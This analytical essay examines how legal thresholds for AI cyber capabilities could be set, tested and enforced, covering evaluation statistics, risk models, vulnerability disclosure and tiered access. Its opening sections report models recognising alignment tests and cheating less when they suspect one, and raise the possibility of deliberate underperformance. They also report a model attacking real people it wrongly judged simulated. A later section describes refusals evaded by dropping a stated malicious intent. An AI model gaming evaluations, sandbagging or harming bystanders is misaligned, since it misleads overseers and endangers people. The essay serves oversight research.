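*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that, in one of AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation examines how a model chooses to behave, such as whether it breaks rules when it has the chance. A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better than usual, so good behaviour in the test is less reassuring.

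The 96% figure does not show that the model hid any hacking ability. The test did not measure capability, and a model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it. Most capability tests, such as retrieving a hidden string from a prepared system, are also easy to recognize as tests, and testers want the model's best effort anyway.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested makes its failures harder to interpret than its successes. If it produces a working exploit without cheating, it has shown that it can, whether or not it suspected a test. But a model could fail on purpose to avoid restrictions, and a tester might mistake this for inability. The 96% figure makes that possibility more worrying because a model has to recognise a test before it can underperform selectively, though recognising a test doesn't mean that it will.

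Some evidence suggests that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a quick and admittedly tentative experiment that added one line to a task, telling the model it was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The previous version barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. Cheating reflects conduct rather than ability, but a tester could run a cyber range with and without such a line and look for a similar gap. A model that was already sure it was in a test might show no gap, so this check would catch only some cases.

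Developers could also report more. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that an internal audit scored 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts as ones where awareness of a test had shaped something the model did. It objects that Anthropic gave little indication of the size or direction of the effect.

A model might also score higher in a test than it would against a target it believed was real, because it may be more willing to attack if it thinks nobody will get hurt. During the AISI test that led to the pause, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task. AISI's researchers later recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). This difference hardly matters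 for a capability threshold, because a criminal can also tell a model that the target is simulated.

### Two successes in ten attempts

Suppose a law restricts any model that "can take over a hardened corporate network without human help". A tester runs a model ten times on a suitable cyber range, with 100 million tokens per attempt, and the model succeeds twice. It is unclear whether the law covers this model, because the law doesn't specify a success rate or a token budget.

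Two successes in ten attempts give a best estimate of 20% for the success rate, but the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 56%. A model with a true rate of 5% would succeed at least twice about 9% of the time, and one with a true rate of 50% would succeed no more than twice about 5% of the time. Whether the measurement is good enough therefore depends on what the law requires the test to show.

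| What the law asks | Result for two in ten |
|---|---|
| Did the model succeed at least once in ten attempts? | It "can" |
| Did it succeed in at least half of its attempts? | It "cannot" |
| Has the regulator shown, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is above 10%? | No, so the model stays unrestricted |
| Has the developer shown, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below 10%? | No, so the law restricts the model |

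The last two questions use the same level and the same evidence but have opposite answers because they put the burden of proof on different parties. If the burden falls on the developer, much larger tests are needed. A model with a true success rate of 10% would fail 29 times in a row slightly less than 5% of the time, so a developer would need 29 straight failures to show that its model's rate was below 10%.

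If one success is enough to cross a legal threshold, the threshold must also specify the number of attempts. A model with a true success rate of 20% has about an 11% chance of failing all ten attempts and about a 33% chance of failing all five if it gets only five, so a developer that wanted to stay below the threshold would prefer five. In the Mythos Preview comparison, AISI gave several models only five attempts at its full budget.

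An attacker may care more about succeeding eventually than about the success rate per attempt. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give an 89% chance of at least one success. At $85 per attempt, the average cost of a success would be $425. On this view, a model that succeeds in two of ten attempts looks very much like one that "can" carry out the attack. But if a company's staff noticed the first attempt, they could block the rest, and the single-attempt rate would be more relevant. Lawmakers would have to specify whether to assume that an attacker can try again after being detected.

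A legal threshold would also need to specify the harness, the budget, the model's initial access, the network's defences and what counts as taking over the network. It would need to define "without human help" too, because an engineer who restarts a stalled run has arguably helped.

Ten attempts are also too few to rank similar models. The newer version of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones six times, and GPT-5.5 solved it three times. If both had the same true success rate, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. The Zero Energy results are much clearer, because twelve successes in twelve attempts imply a true success rate above about 74%. The remaining doubt about that model is therefore about the network rather than the number of attempts.

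### Can an imperfect test support a rule?

The best reply to these objections is that the law already relies on imperfect tests. Car makers crash new models into a standard barrier at a fixed speed, although few real accidents look like that. The test is useful because every maker faces the same conditions and regulators can require a safety margin. A cyber rule could similarly avoid arguments about what a model can do in general by defining the threshold as a score under stated conditions, such as one success in 20 attempts on a specified cyber range with a given budget and harness.

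This answers the complaint about vagueness but doesn't remove the other problems, and fixed conditions can make one of them worse by making the test easier to recognise. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test lasted. A model could in principle recognise a test and show less capability during it, even if its developer didn't intend this. To prevent that, testers would need to vary the details of the range while keeping its difficulty constant, which is harder than reusing the same one.

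The US Department of Energy describes a system called Stormbreaker that lets users change one component at a time, such as the tools or the instructions, and measure the effect. It can also make a scenario steadily harder until the model fails. A regulator could use the first function to measure how much a better harness raises a score, and the second to replace a test before every model passes it.

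The safety margin would have to cover growth as well as measurement error. Suppose legislators are worried about models that can complete, alone, tasks that would take an expert 40 hours, and they set the trigger at ten hours. Capability would have to double twice to go from the trigger to 40 hours, which would take about nine months at AISI's February rate. If it doubled every two months, it would take four months. AISI's tasks could only just support a ten-hour trigger, since the longest takes 12 hours.

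A wide margin also restricts some models that pose little danger, and the people who lose access may be defenders. This is easier to accept if crossing the threshold triggers further testing or a notice to the regulator rather than a ban. The margin should probably be wider for a model whose weights the developer plans to publish. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can tighten access when a better harness appears, but nobody can recall copies that others have already downloaded.

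## Can a threshold be set on risk of harm instead?

A legislator could limit the harm itself, for example by capping the extra damage from cyberattacks that a model may cause in a year. Tests of whether a model can take over a particular network would then matter only as evidence about harm. However, someone has to estimate the harm before it happens, and the best estimates so far have ranges of tenfold or more. They can help decide where to set a capability threshold, but they are too uncertain to determine on their own whether a company may release a model.

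### From a limit on harm to a capability level

Koessler and colleagues propose deriving capability thresholds from a limit on the risk of harm. A regulator or company first sets that limit. It then builds a risk model by mapping the routes from a capability to the harm and estimating how likely the harm is. Finally, it uses the risk model to find the capability level at which the risk would exceed the limit, and the safety measures that would bring the risk back down. That level becomes the capability threshold, and testers check AI models against it in the usual way.

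In 2024, developers mostly set capability thresholds by asking whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, without asking how likely that harm was. This can make thresholds too strict for some dangers and too lax for others.

A usable limit must specify a period, a territory and the kinds of attack that count, as well as a number. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months may suit the business cycle, and that the territory may have to be the whole world because attackers can reach any connected system. The kinds of attack matter because their risks add up. US rules for rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million each from debris, toxic release and blast. Regulators later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. A cyber regulator that set separate limits for ransomware, worms and espionage would similarly be accepting the sum of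 the three.

For now, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. Their reasons include the short record of incidents, the motive to estimate low, and the split in relevant knowledge between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold intelligence about attackers. An estimate above the limit might require the company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests. A company could keep a capability threshold that its estimates suggest is too lax if it had good reasons to distrust the estimates. This approach is sensible for a company acting in good faith, but it leaves almost as much discretion as the vague wording in developers' own policies.

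### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A thousand criminal groups each attempt ten attacks a year, 2% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The yearly loss is the product of the four numbers:

1,000 × 10 × 0.02 × $500,000 = $100 million

An AI model then lets each group make 15 attempts a year. It may also raise the success rate to 3%, or only to 2.2%.

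| | Without AI | With AI, 3% succeed | With AI, 2.2% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 10,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Successful attacks | 200 | 450 | 330 |
| Yearly loss | $100 million | $225 million | $165 million |

If the law prohibits AI from more than doubling the loss, the model breaks the limit in the first case but not in the second. The outcome changes at a success rate of about 2.7%.

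That rate is hard to observe. If investigators reconstructed 500 attempts and found 15 successes, their best estimate would be 3%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.7% to 4.9% and so include both cases. They would probably have less data than this, because many victims don't report successful attacks and don't notice failed ones. The other inputs can also change the result. If the model also attracted 250 new groups as capable as the existing ones, the loss at a 2.2% success rate would rise to about $206 million and exceed the limit.

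"No more than double" is also a poor way to write the limit. Koessler and colleagues say that a limit on added risk should be absolute, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Doubling allows $100 million of extra damage here, but it would allow $50 billion for a type of crime that already costs that much. A limit of $100 million in extra damage a year would be equally strict in both cases and would not loosen as crime grows.

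To turn this limit into a capability threshold, someone would have to find the test score at which criminals using the model would succeed 2.7% of the time. No formula gives that score, so it has to come largely from expert judgement.

### What cybercrime already costs

A limit on added harm needs a baseline estimate of the harm that would occur without the AI system. Published estimates of total cybercrime damage range from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars a year. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* reviews 27 of them and warns that security vendors have a commercial incentive to inflate theirs.

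GovAI built its own estimate by scaling up the results of a UK government survey of businesses and a US academic survey of individuals to cover the world. It then added defence costs, taken from global spending on cybersecurity.

| Type of cost | Estimate per year |
|---|---|
| Individuals' direct losses | $200 billion |
| Businesses' direct losses and response costs | $200 billion |
| Additional defence spending | $100 billion |
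| Total | $500 billion (90% interval: $100 billion to $1 trillion) |

The total leaves out stolen intellectual property, damaged reputations and harm to national security. It also includes defence spending, so if companies reacted to AI by buying more protection, cybercrime would appear to cost more even if criminals stole less.

On these figures, a 20% rise would add $100 billion, which GovAI says is enough damage for some companies' policies to call for more safeguards. Criminals could cause that rise just by committing existing crimes more efficiently. But the percentage needed depends heavily on the baseline. If cybercrime really costs $100 billion, it would have to double to add the same amount, and if it costs $1 trillion, a 10% rise would be enough.

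GovAI also concedes that the data are too incomplete to detect a gradual AI-driven increase directly. A model could therefore push total cybercrime past a limit without anyone being able to prove it. The baseline is more useful as a guide to scale, because it shows that many ordinary crimes can together cost far more than the single billion-dollar incidents covered by state laws.

### SaferAI's nine attack models

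Researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, and their collaborators have gone furthest in connecting test scores to losses. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model multiplies the same four quantities as the worked example: attackers, attempts, success rate and damage. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes the general method.

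The first step is a baseline for a world in which attackers gain almost nothing from AI. Murray and colleagues took their figures from government agencies, police, security companies and the media, mostly from before criminals widely adopted AI, and had experts correct them. They split the success rate into the steps of an attack, using MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, and assumed that an attack fails if any necessary step fails. Small improvements at each step therefore compound. An attack with six steps, each with a 50% chance of success, succeeds 1.6% of the time. If AI raises each chance to 60%, the attack succeeds 4.7% of the time, almost three times as often.

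Next, experts estimate how the inputs would change if attackers had a model of a given ability. Murray and colleagues measured ability with two benchmarks, Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real vulnerabilities. For one of the nine scenarios, nine cybersecurity experts took part in a Delphi study, in which they gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. To scale up the estimation, the researchers also used language models to simulate experts, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible values. Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation repeatedly drew random values from the experts' ranges and combined them to produce a range of possible yearly losses instead of a single figure.

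In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of 2025 raised the expected loss above the baseline. Murray and colleagues had included only scenarios in which they expected AI to help attackers, which weakens this evidence. AI did not consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones. This finding is more informative, because several developers' thresholds focus on people with little or moderate skill. None of the four quantities accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios, so a rule based only on success rates would miss much of it.

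The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and they disagreed more as the benchmark tasks became harder. The language models' estimates of uplift in these quantities were often lower, and were given with more certainty. They differed most from the human estimates at the highest levels of AI capability, which are the levels a threshold is meant to identify. The models are therefore a poor check on the method, although they can extend it inexpensively.

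Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, although several of the scenarios depend on it. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They published the numbers so that experts who disagree can identify which input they reject.

### AI-assisted worms

A worm is a malicious program that copies itself from one computer to another. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, study worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data, as NotPetya did. They conclude that the main obstacle to making one today is obtaining an "elite exploit". Such an exploit needs no action by the victim, lets the attacker run code remotely, gains high-level permissions and works on software running on more than ten million systems.

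Part of their evidence is what followed a leak in April 2017, when a group called the Shadow Brokers published elite exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed. Within two months, attackers had used them in two worms, WannaCry and NotPetya. Before 2005, when security was weaker, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands or millions of machines. Many people therefore seem willing to release a worm but no longer able to make one that spreads widely.

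The risk model has five classes of attacker, from hobbyists to the most capable states. Each class has a capability, which is the probability that its members could launch such a worm within a year, and a willingness, which is the probability that at least one of them would do so if able. Multiplying the two gives *p*, the probability of an attack from that class. The probability of at least one attack from any class is then:

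1 − (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>3</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>4</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>5</sub>)

For example, if only two classes posed a threat, with probabilities of 10% and 20%, the total would be 28%, slightly less than 30% because both might attack in the same year. If the first worm would cost $10 billion, the expected damage would be $2.8 billion.

Halstead and Righetti make this calculation twice. They first assume no further progress in AI. They then assume that a study has found that AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop elite exploits with three months of full-time work. The difference between the two results is the added risk. By default, they assume an open-weight AI model with no safeguards, so their figures would be too high for a well-guarded commercial service.

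The inputs come from the history of worms, the researchers' own judgement and a survey of cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. The survey was small, with 21 respondents in the first round and 17 in the second. Only four of the 17 were cybersecurity experts. Halstead and Righetti supplied the damage figures themselves, using a range of $1 billion to $150 billion per attack.

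The risk model estimates the added damage at roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Experts and superforecasters in the survey also directly estimated the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026. The median estimate if AI had this capability was 41% among experts, 3.5 times their baseline, and 15% among superforecasters, three times theirs.

Other answers were less convincing. Without better AI, the median respondents expected worms to cause $10 billion to $15 billion of damage in a year, about ten times what the record since 2009 suggests. Halstead and Righetti call these baseline figures implausible and give them less weight. The estimates are good enough to distinguish a billion-dollar risk from a million-dollar one, but probably not a $3 billion risk from a $6 billion one.

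That may be enough to set a capability threshold. Halstead and Righetti leave open how much risk is acceptable, but a regulator that allowed no more than $1 billion of added expected damage a year would have good reason to restrict models with this capability. Koessler and colleagues describe deriving a threshold this way, by choosing the capability first and then estimating the harm. The resulting threshold specifies the attacker's skill, the time allowed, the success rate and the kind of exploit, so it is far more precise than most developers' wording.

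The median forecasts were that this capability would arrive in 2029 or later. After Anthropic developed Claude Mythos in 2026, Halstead and Righetti wrote that those forecasts looked conservative and that an open-weight model at the same level without safeguards might already qualify. The open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro now roughly matches Claude Mythos 5 on some of AISI's cyber ranges. But those ranges did not test whether a model could help moderately skilled people develop elite exploits, so the hypothetical study is well worth running.

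The risk model also leaves out the additional risk from worms that rewrite themselves after release. Scientific American has reported on an AI-powered laboratory prototype that can learn instead of following fixed instructions.

### A Bayesian network for phishing

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable, or node, has several possible states and a probability for each. An arrow from one node to another means the first affects the probabilities of the second. When new evidence changes one node, an algorithm recalculates the others.

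Jackson and colleagues sketch such a network for phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to obtain passwords, money or access. The nodes on the attacker's side include how well the AI writes, how well it tailors messages to recipients and how much of the campaign it automates. The defender's side includes email filtering. The final node is whether an employee opens a malicious email.

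The probabilities would come from tests of AI models, threat reports, past counts of phishing attacks and studies of how people respond. Experts would fill the gaps, with more confident answers counting for more.

A very small network shows how the calculation works. Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment in which 54% of people clicked on a link in automated, personalised messages, compared with 12% for traditional phishing. If 40% of phishing messages are automated and personalised, the rest are traditional, and a filter stops nine in ten of each kind, then 28.8% of the messages that get through produce a click, or about 2.9% of all messages sent. If a new model raises the share of personalised messages to 80%, about 4.6% of all messages sent produce a click.

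An investigator can also use the network to reason from effects to causes. In the first case, learning that an employee clicked raises the probability that the message was of the better kind from 40% to 75%. With a larger network, a regulator could use the same reasoning to find which capability contributed most to a rise in successful attacks.

Better defences would enter the calculation in the same way. In the experiment just mentioned, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of phishing messages with no false alarms. If a company's filter were that good and caught both kinds equally well, the 4.6% would fall to about 1.3%.

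However, Jackson and colleagues do not calculate any actual risk with their network, which is only an illustration. They say there is no standard method for turning test results into probabilities. The network also stops at an opened email, so it would need further nodes for stolen passwords and lost money before anyone could compare its output with a limit on harm. SaferAI's models do produce a dollar figure, but they rely on simplifications, such as treating each step of an attack as a complete success or a complete failure. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, treats the scenario method and the Bayesian network as the two main approaches in a field with few publications.

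### Thin data and linked attacks

The most obvious objection to these estimates is that they all depend on sparse data and a great deal of judgement. Halstead and Righetti reply that the main alternative, qualitative judgement, is also prone to bias and is harder to examine. People in their survey disagreed especially about how willing states are to release worms and how capable mid-level attackers are, so researchers know what to study next. Publishing ranges also makes readers less likely to mistake a guess for a measurement.

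This is a convincing reason to estimate risk but a weaker reason to enforce limits based on the estimates. In the worked example, an honest range of $165 million to $225 million includes the $200 million limit, so the law would still have to specify who bears the burden of proof. Updating the estimate helps, but it depends on new evidence, and developers may release several models before investigators understand last year's crimes. Asking more experts helps too, but the forecasts of 2029 or later show that a whole panel can underestimate the pace of progress.

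The rate of rare disasters is harder to estimate. Only two data-damaging worms have caused at least $1 billion in damage since 2009, which is statistically consistent with a long-run rate anywhere from about one every 70 years to one every two or three years. Estimating parts of the risk separately reduces some of this uncertainty, because the many smaller worms before 2005 are evidence of attackers' willingness to release worms, even though they are little evidence of how much damage one would cause today.

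The worked example treats attacks as separate, but they may also be linked, because groups that use the same AI model might all find the same flaw in the same popular program. Then nine years out of ten might pass with no successful attacks, and in the tenth year 4,500 of the 15,000 attempts might succeed. The average loss would still be $225 million a year, but the bad year would cost $2.25 billion, which insurers and hospitals would find much harder to cope with than a steady loss.

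A limit on the average therefore needs a second limit on very large losses. Dutch nuclear rules set one by requiring that an accident killing ten times as many people be a hundred times less likely. A cyber regulator could copy this rule, but would then depend most on estimates for the rarest events, and those estimates are the least reliable.

### Blame shared among many models

A limit for each model is also difficult to apply because it can be hard to tell how much harm any one model causes. Suppose that five equally capable models together raise the yearly loss from $100 million to $225 million. If one developer withdrew its model, criminals would switch to the other four and the loss would hardly change, so each developer could truthfully say that its own model adds almost nothing. Dividing the extra $125 million equally would assign $25 million to each model, well below a limit of $100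 million per model.

Koessler and colleagues also worry that if companies may include their competitors' expected models in the baseline, each might behave recklessly partly because it assumes the others will. They say regulators need to define the baseline clearly, but do not settle on one.

Murray and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing a world in which AI gives attackers no significant help with one in which every attacker in the scenario has full use of a model at a given level of capability. They therefore estimate the harm from that level of capability, whichever company reaches it. This is the right comparison for setting a capability threshold that applies to every developer, but a poor basis for fining one company for the damage its own model caused.

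## How can a threshold leave room for defenders?

A limit on added harm mainly measures how much a capability helps attackers. Enforcing it would also take the capability away from defenders, who have to find a flaw before they can fix it. While testing Claude Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). That was more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. A ban on models at Mythos Preview's level would probably have left most of those flaws in the browser for longer.

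### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

Defenders arguably gain more than attackers because they can go first. A developer can scan its code before release, has permission to test it, and can protect every user with one fix. An attacker with a similar model would then tend to find flaws the developer has already removed. Anthropic expects models like Mythos Preview to eventually make software far more secure, because developers will catch flaws before anyone installs the code.

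The opposing argument is that an attacker needs only one flaw. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws and an attacker has a 5% chance of finding each one. The attacker will almost certainly find at least one. If the developer fixes 90 of them, the attacker still has a 40% chance of finding at least one of the other ten, or 65% if an AI model doubles the chance of finding each flaw. The real figures might be lower, since the developer has probably fixed the flaws that were easiest to find. But a fix protects only the people who install it, and attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw.

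The balance therefore depends heavily on how quickly developers write fixes and users install them.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed in 2026

Anthropic publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. Anyone can inspect and reuse this software, and volunteers often maintain it. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the May figures, and the November figures come from Anthropic.

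| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported flaws not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The backlog tripled even though the share of flaws patched doubled. Between the two dates, maintainers received about 21 reports and fixed about three flaws a day. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic sent no more reports. Anthropic probably undercounts fixes, because maintainers don't always announce them.

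Claude models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws by November, but most never reached a maintainer. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those. Anthropic says human review limits the pace. Some maintainers had already asked the company in May to slow down its reports.

Companies that fix their own code patch vulnerabilities faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a tool for scanning and repairing code, its users patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities using a model that was already publicly available.

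Critics question Anthropic's figures. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) objects that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that the company withheld the details. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's detailed ledger, while its dashboard showed 421. Claude also rated 91.5% of a set of flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, but the comparison uses Anthropic's own records. Counts of "serious" flaws that rely on Claude's ratings are therefore probably too high.

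Users are also slow to install fixes. Verizon's yearly study of data breaches found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of those under attack, down from 38% a year earlier, according to Information Security Buzz. The median time to fix one rose from 32 to 43 days. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that exploited vulnerabilities overtook stolen passwords as the most common way into a network for the first time in 19 years. The study covers incidents up to October 2025, before Mythos Preview existed.

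Attackers seem to be getting faster, though estimates of their speed differ greatly. The security company Rapid7 found that the median time between a flaw's publication and its appearance on the government's list fell from 8.5 to 5 days in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure*. The median for VulnCheck's own list of exploited flaws fell from 120 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Attackers are weeks ahead of the typical company by Rapid7's figure, but the typical company patches first by VulnCheck's.

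So far, attacks have not increased as much as discoveries of new flaws. VulnCheck reports that newly exploited flaws amounted to 1.4% of newly published ones in the first half of 2026, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. Attackers had exploited about 1% of AI-discovered flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. These figures may rise, since victims often notice an intrusion late.

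Defenders appear to gain most when one organisation writes the code, fixes it and updates its users, as Mozilla does. Attackers have a better chance when overworked volunteers must write the fix and thousands of companies must install it. This is a reason to give defenders a head start rather than ban the capability for everyone.

### Project Glasswing

A developer can give defenders a head start by controlling who may use a capability, for what work and on whose systems. It also keeps records to detect abuse.

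On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for securing critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. The software developer Willison (2026) supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

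The first group had about 50 members, and within weeks they had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical in severity. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any of these organisations' code could be catastrophic, and that for most it could affect more than 100 million people. New members had to meet security requirements, but the announcement does not list them or describe what Anthropic logs.

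### Fable and Mythos

In May, Anthropic wrote that no company had safeguards strong enough for a general release of such a model. It later split the model into two products, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has safeguards that block or limit risky work in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations and individuals must apply to use Mythos.

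The safeguards seem to hinder ordinary users little in at least one field, since Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3% on a test of scientific research tasks. A legal capability threshold would have more trouble separating the two products, because they would get the same result on a test with safeguards off. A rule that treated them differently would have to refer to safeguards and access as well as capability.

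Security professionals apply for access to Mythos through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has had three tiers since October. OpenAI launched a similar scheme alongside GPT-5.3-Codex in February, announcing it in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). It now calls the scheme Daybreak and divides it into Blue and Red tiers.

| Tier | Who qualifies | What the company checks | What it logs |
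|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Security teams, open-source maintainers and individual researchers | Identity and planned work; organisations also attest to their login security | Usage data, with human review of automated alerts |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Penetration-testing firms and in-house attack teams, up to 75 users | Also evidence of expertise, and an attestation that staff have had background checks | Same |
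| Anthropic, Specialized | Teams that test systems such as power grids, up to 25 users | Also authority to test such systems, in a joint review with the US government | Same |
| OpenAI, Blue | Individuals and organisations doing defensive work | Identity and planned work; individuals also need a physical security key | Usage data, unless OpenAI separately agrees otherwise |
| OpenAI, Red | Organisations doing authorised offensive testing | Stronger verification and access controls | Same |

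Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default, although some organisations are exempt. At every tier, Anthropic prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and attacks that cause physical damage. OpenAI's contract ties access to named accounts and requires customers to report suspected misuse. *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that OpenAI's checks will not prevent all misuse.

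OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of how its access levels worked in May. A user asks for a working exploit for a published flaw. The ordinary model refuses, while the version for vetted defenders writes the exploit. The user then asks to run it against a live website. The vetted version refuses, but the specialised cyber model builds the attack and tries it on a test server. The second request doesn't prove that the user has permission to attack the website, so OpenAI relies on its earlier checks of the user and on monitoring.

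The small firm with the penetration-testing agent could try to rebuild its product on Mythos. Anthropic accepts small testing firms that have been registered for at least a year, advertise their services, employ two certified testers and can show recent work. If approved, the firm could apply separately to have its own staff run tests for customers. But it couldn't let customers direct the agent, because Anthropic does not yet accept applications for such products. OpenAI does not allow customer-facing use under Daybreak either, and refers such companies to a separate partner programme.

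### Judging a request by its content

Vetting establishes who a user is, but a model still has to decide how to answer each request, including those from unvetted users. Many refusal policies rely on broad topics or on the user's stated purpose. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) show how unreliable this can be. They asked three leading models to collect password files from a company's cloud storage and then erase the logs. All three refused when the request began with an openly malicious statement, but complied when asked to perform the same actions without it.

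Linder and colleagues propose judging a request by five features instead of its stated purpose. The first three are how much of an attack the answer would carry out, how much harm the attack could do, and how much expertise the answer demonstrates. The other two are how much the answer could improve security and how often legitimate users make such requests. Security experts refined the list by looking for pairs of requests that had the same ratings but seemed to deserve different answers.

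Under the framework, each organisation sets its own decision rule. Linder and colleagues illustrate this with three policies. The strictest allows only requests with low potential harm and at least moderate defensive benefit. Two of their examples show how the policies differ. In one, a user wants safer settings for an organisation's internet domain, and in the other, a user wants a network monitor to stop raising alerts about data transfers to certain addresses outside business hours.

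| | Safer domain settings | Fewer alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an attack carried out | Almost none | Minimal |
| Potential harm | Medium | Medium |
| Expertise | 3–10 years' experience | 3–10 years' experience |
| Defensive benefit | Significant | Moderate |
| Frequency among legitimate users | Quite uncommon | Quite uncommon |
| Most permissive policy | Allow | Allow |
| Middle policy | Allow | Refuse |
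| Strictest policy | Refuse | Refuse |

The second request might come from an engineer setting up nightly backups or from a thief preparing to copy files. A rule based on topic could easily miss it, because it contains no exploit and reads like routine administration. The strictest policy refuses even the first request, and Linder and colleagues acknowledge that this policy would block many legitimate requests.

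The ratings still require judgement. Experts disagreed, for example, about how much skill it takes to extract data from a certain Windows file. An attacker can also split an operation into requests that each look harmless, as the GTG-1002 group did, so developers need to monitor whole sessions as well as individual requests.

Ignoring a user's stated purpose prevents intruders from getting help by lying about it, but it also gives a penetration tester with a signed contract the same answer as an intruder. Linder and colleagues therefore suggest combining their ratings with tiered access, so that a verified tester could receive help that an anonymous user could not.

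### Small defenders and independent researchers

Access rules can shut out people who find many flaws but work without the backing of a large employer. This objection was strong in April, when Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's wider access with the roughly 40 organisations getting Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

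Both companies have since opened their lower tiers to individuals, and Anthropic aims to decide on those applications within two days. People without any approval can still use the public models to review their own code. The remaining gap is in offensive work, because individuals can't apply for either company's Red tier. The model may therefore still refuse to help an independent researcher who develops exploits to prove that flaws are real. Anthropic's Red Team reviews also take longer than the two-week target because of high demand.

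This gap would be difficult to remove entirely. A company can show accreditations, past contracts and managers who answer for its staff, while a lone researcher may have little more than a passport and a list of software flaws they have found and published. A public body or professional association could vouch for these researchers, much as accreditation bodies already do for testing firms.

### Companies that choose whom to protect

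A developer that controls access also influences whose software gets repaired first. Anthropic selected the Glasswing members using its own estimates of how many people an attack would affect. Under the October version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic may turn down an organisation because of the legal environment it operates in, or because it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion and OpenAI reserves a similar right, so a hospital that loses access could appeal only to the company that removed it.

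One argument for letting the developer decide who gets access is that somebody has to, and the developer knows the model best and can watch how people use it. Anthropic also publishes its criteria, lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, and shares the review of its top tier with the US government. The government's role in choosing "trusted partners" raises separate problems.

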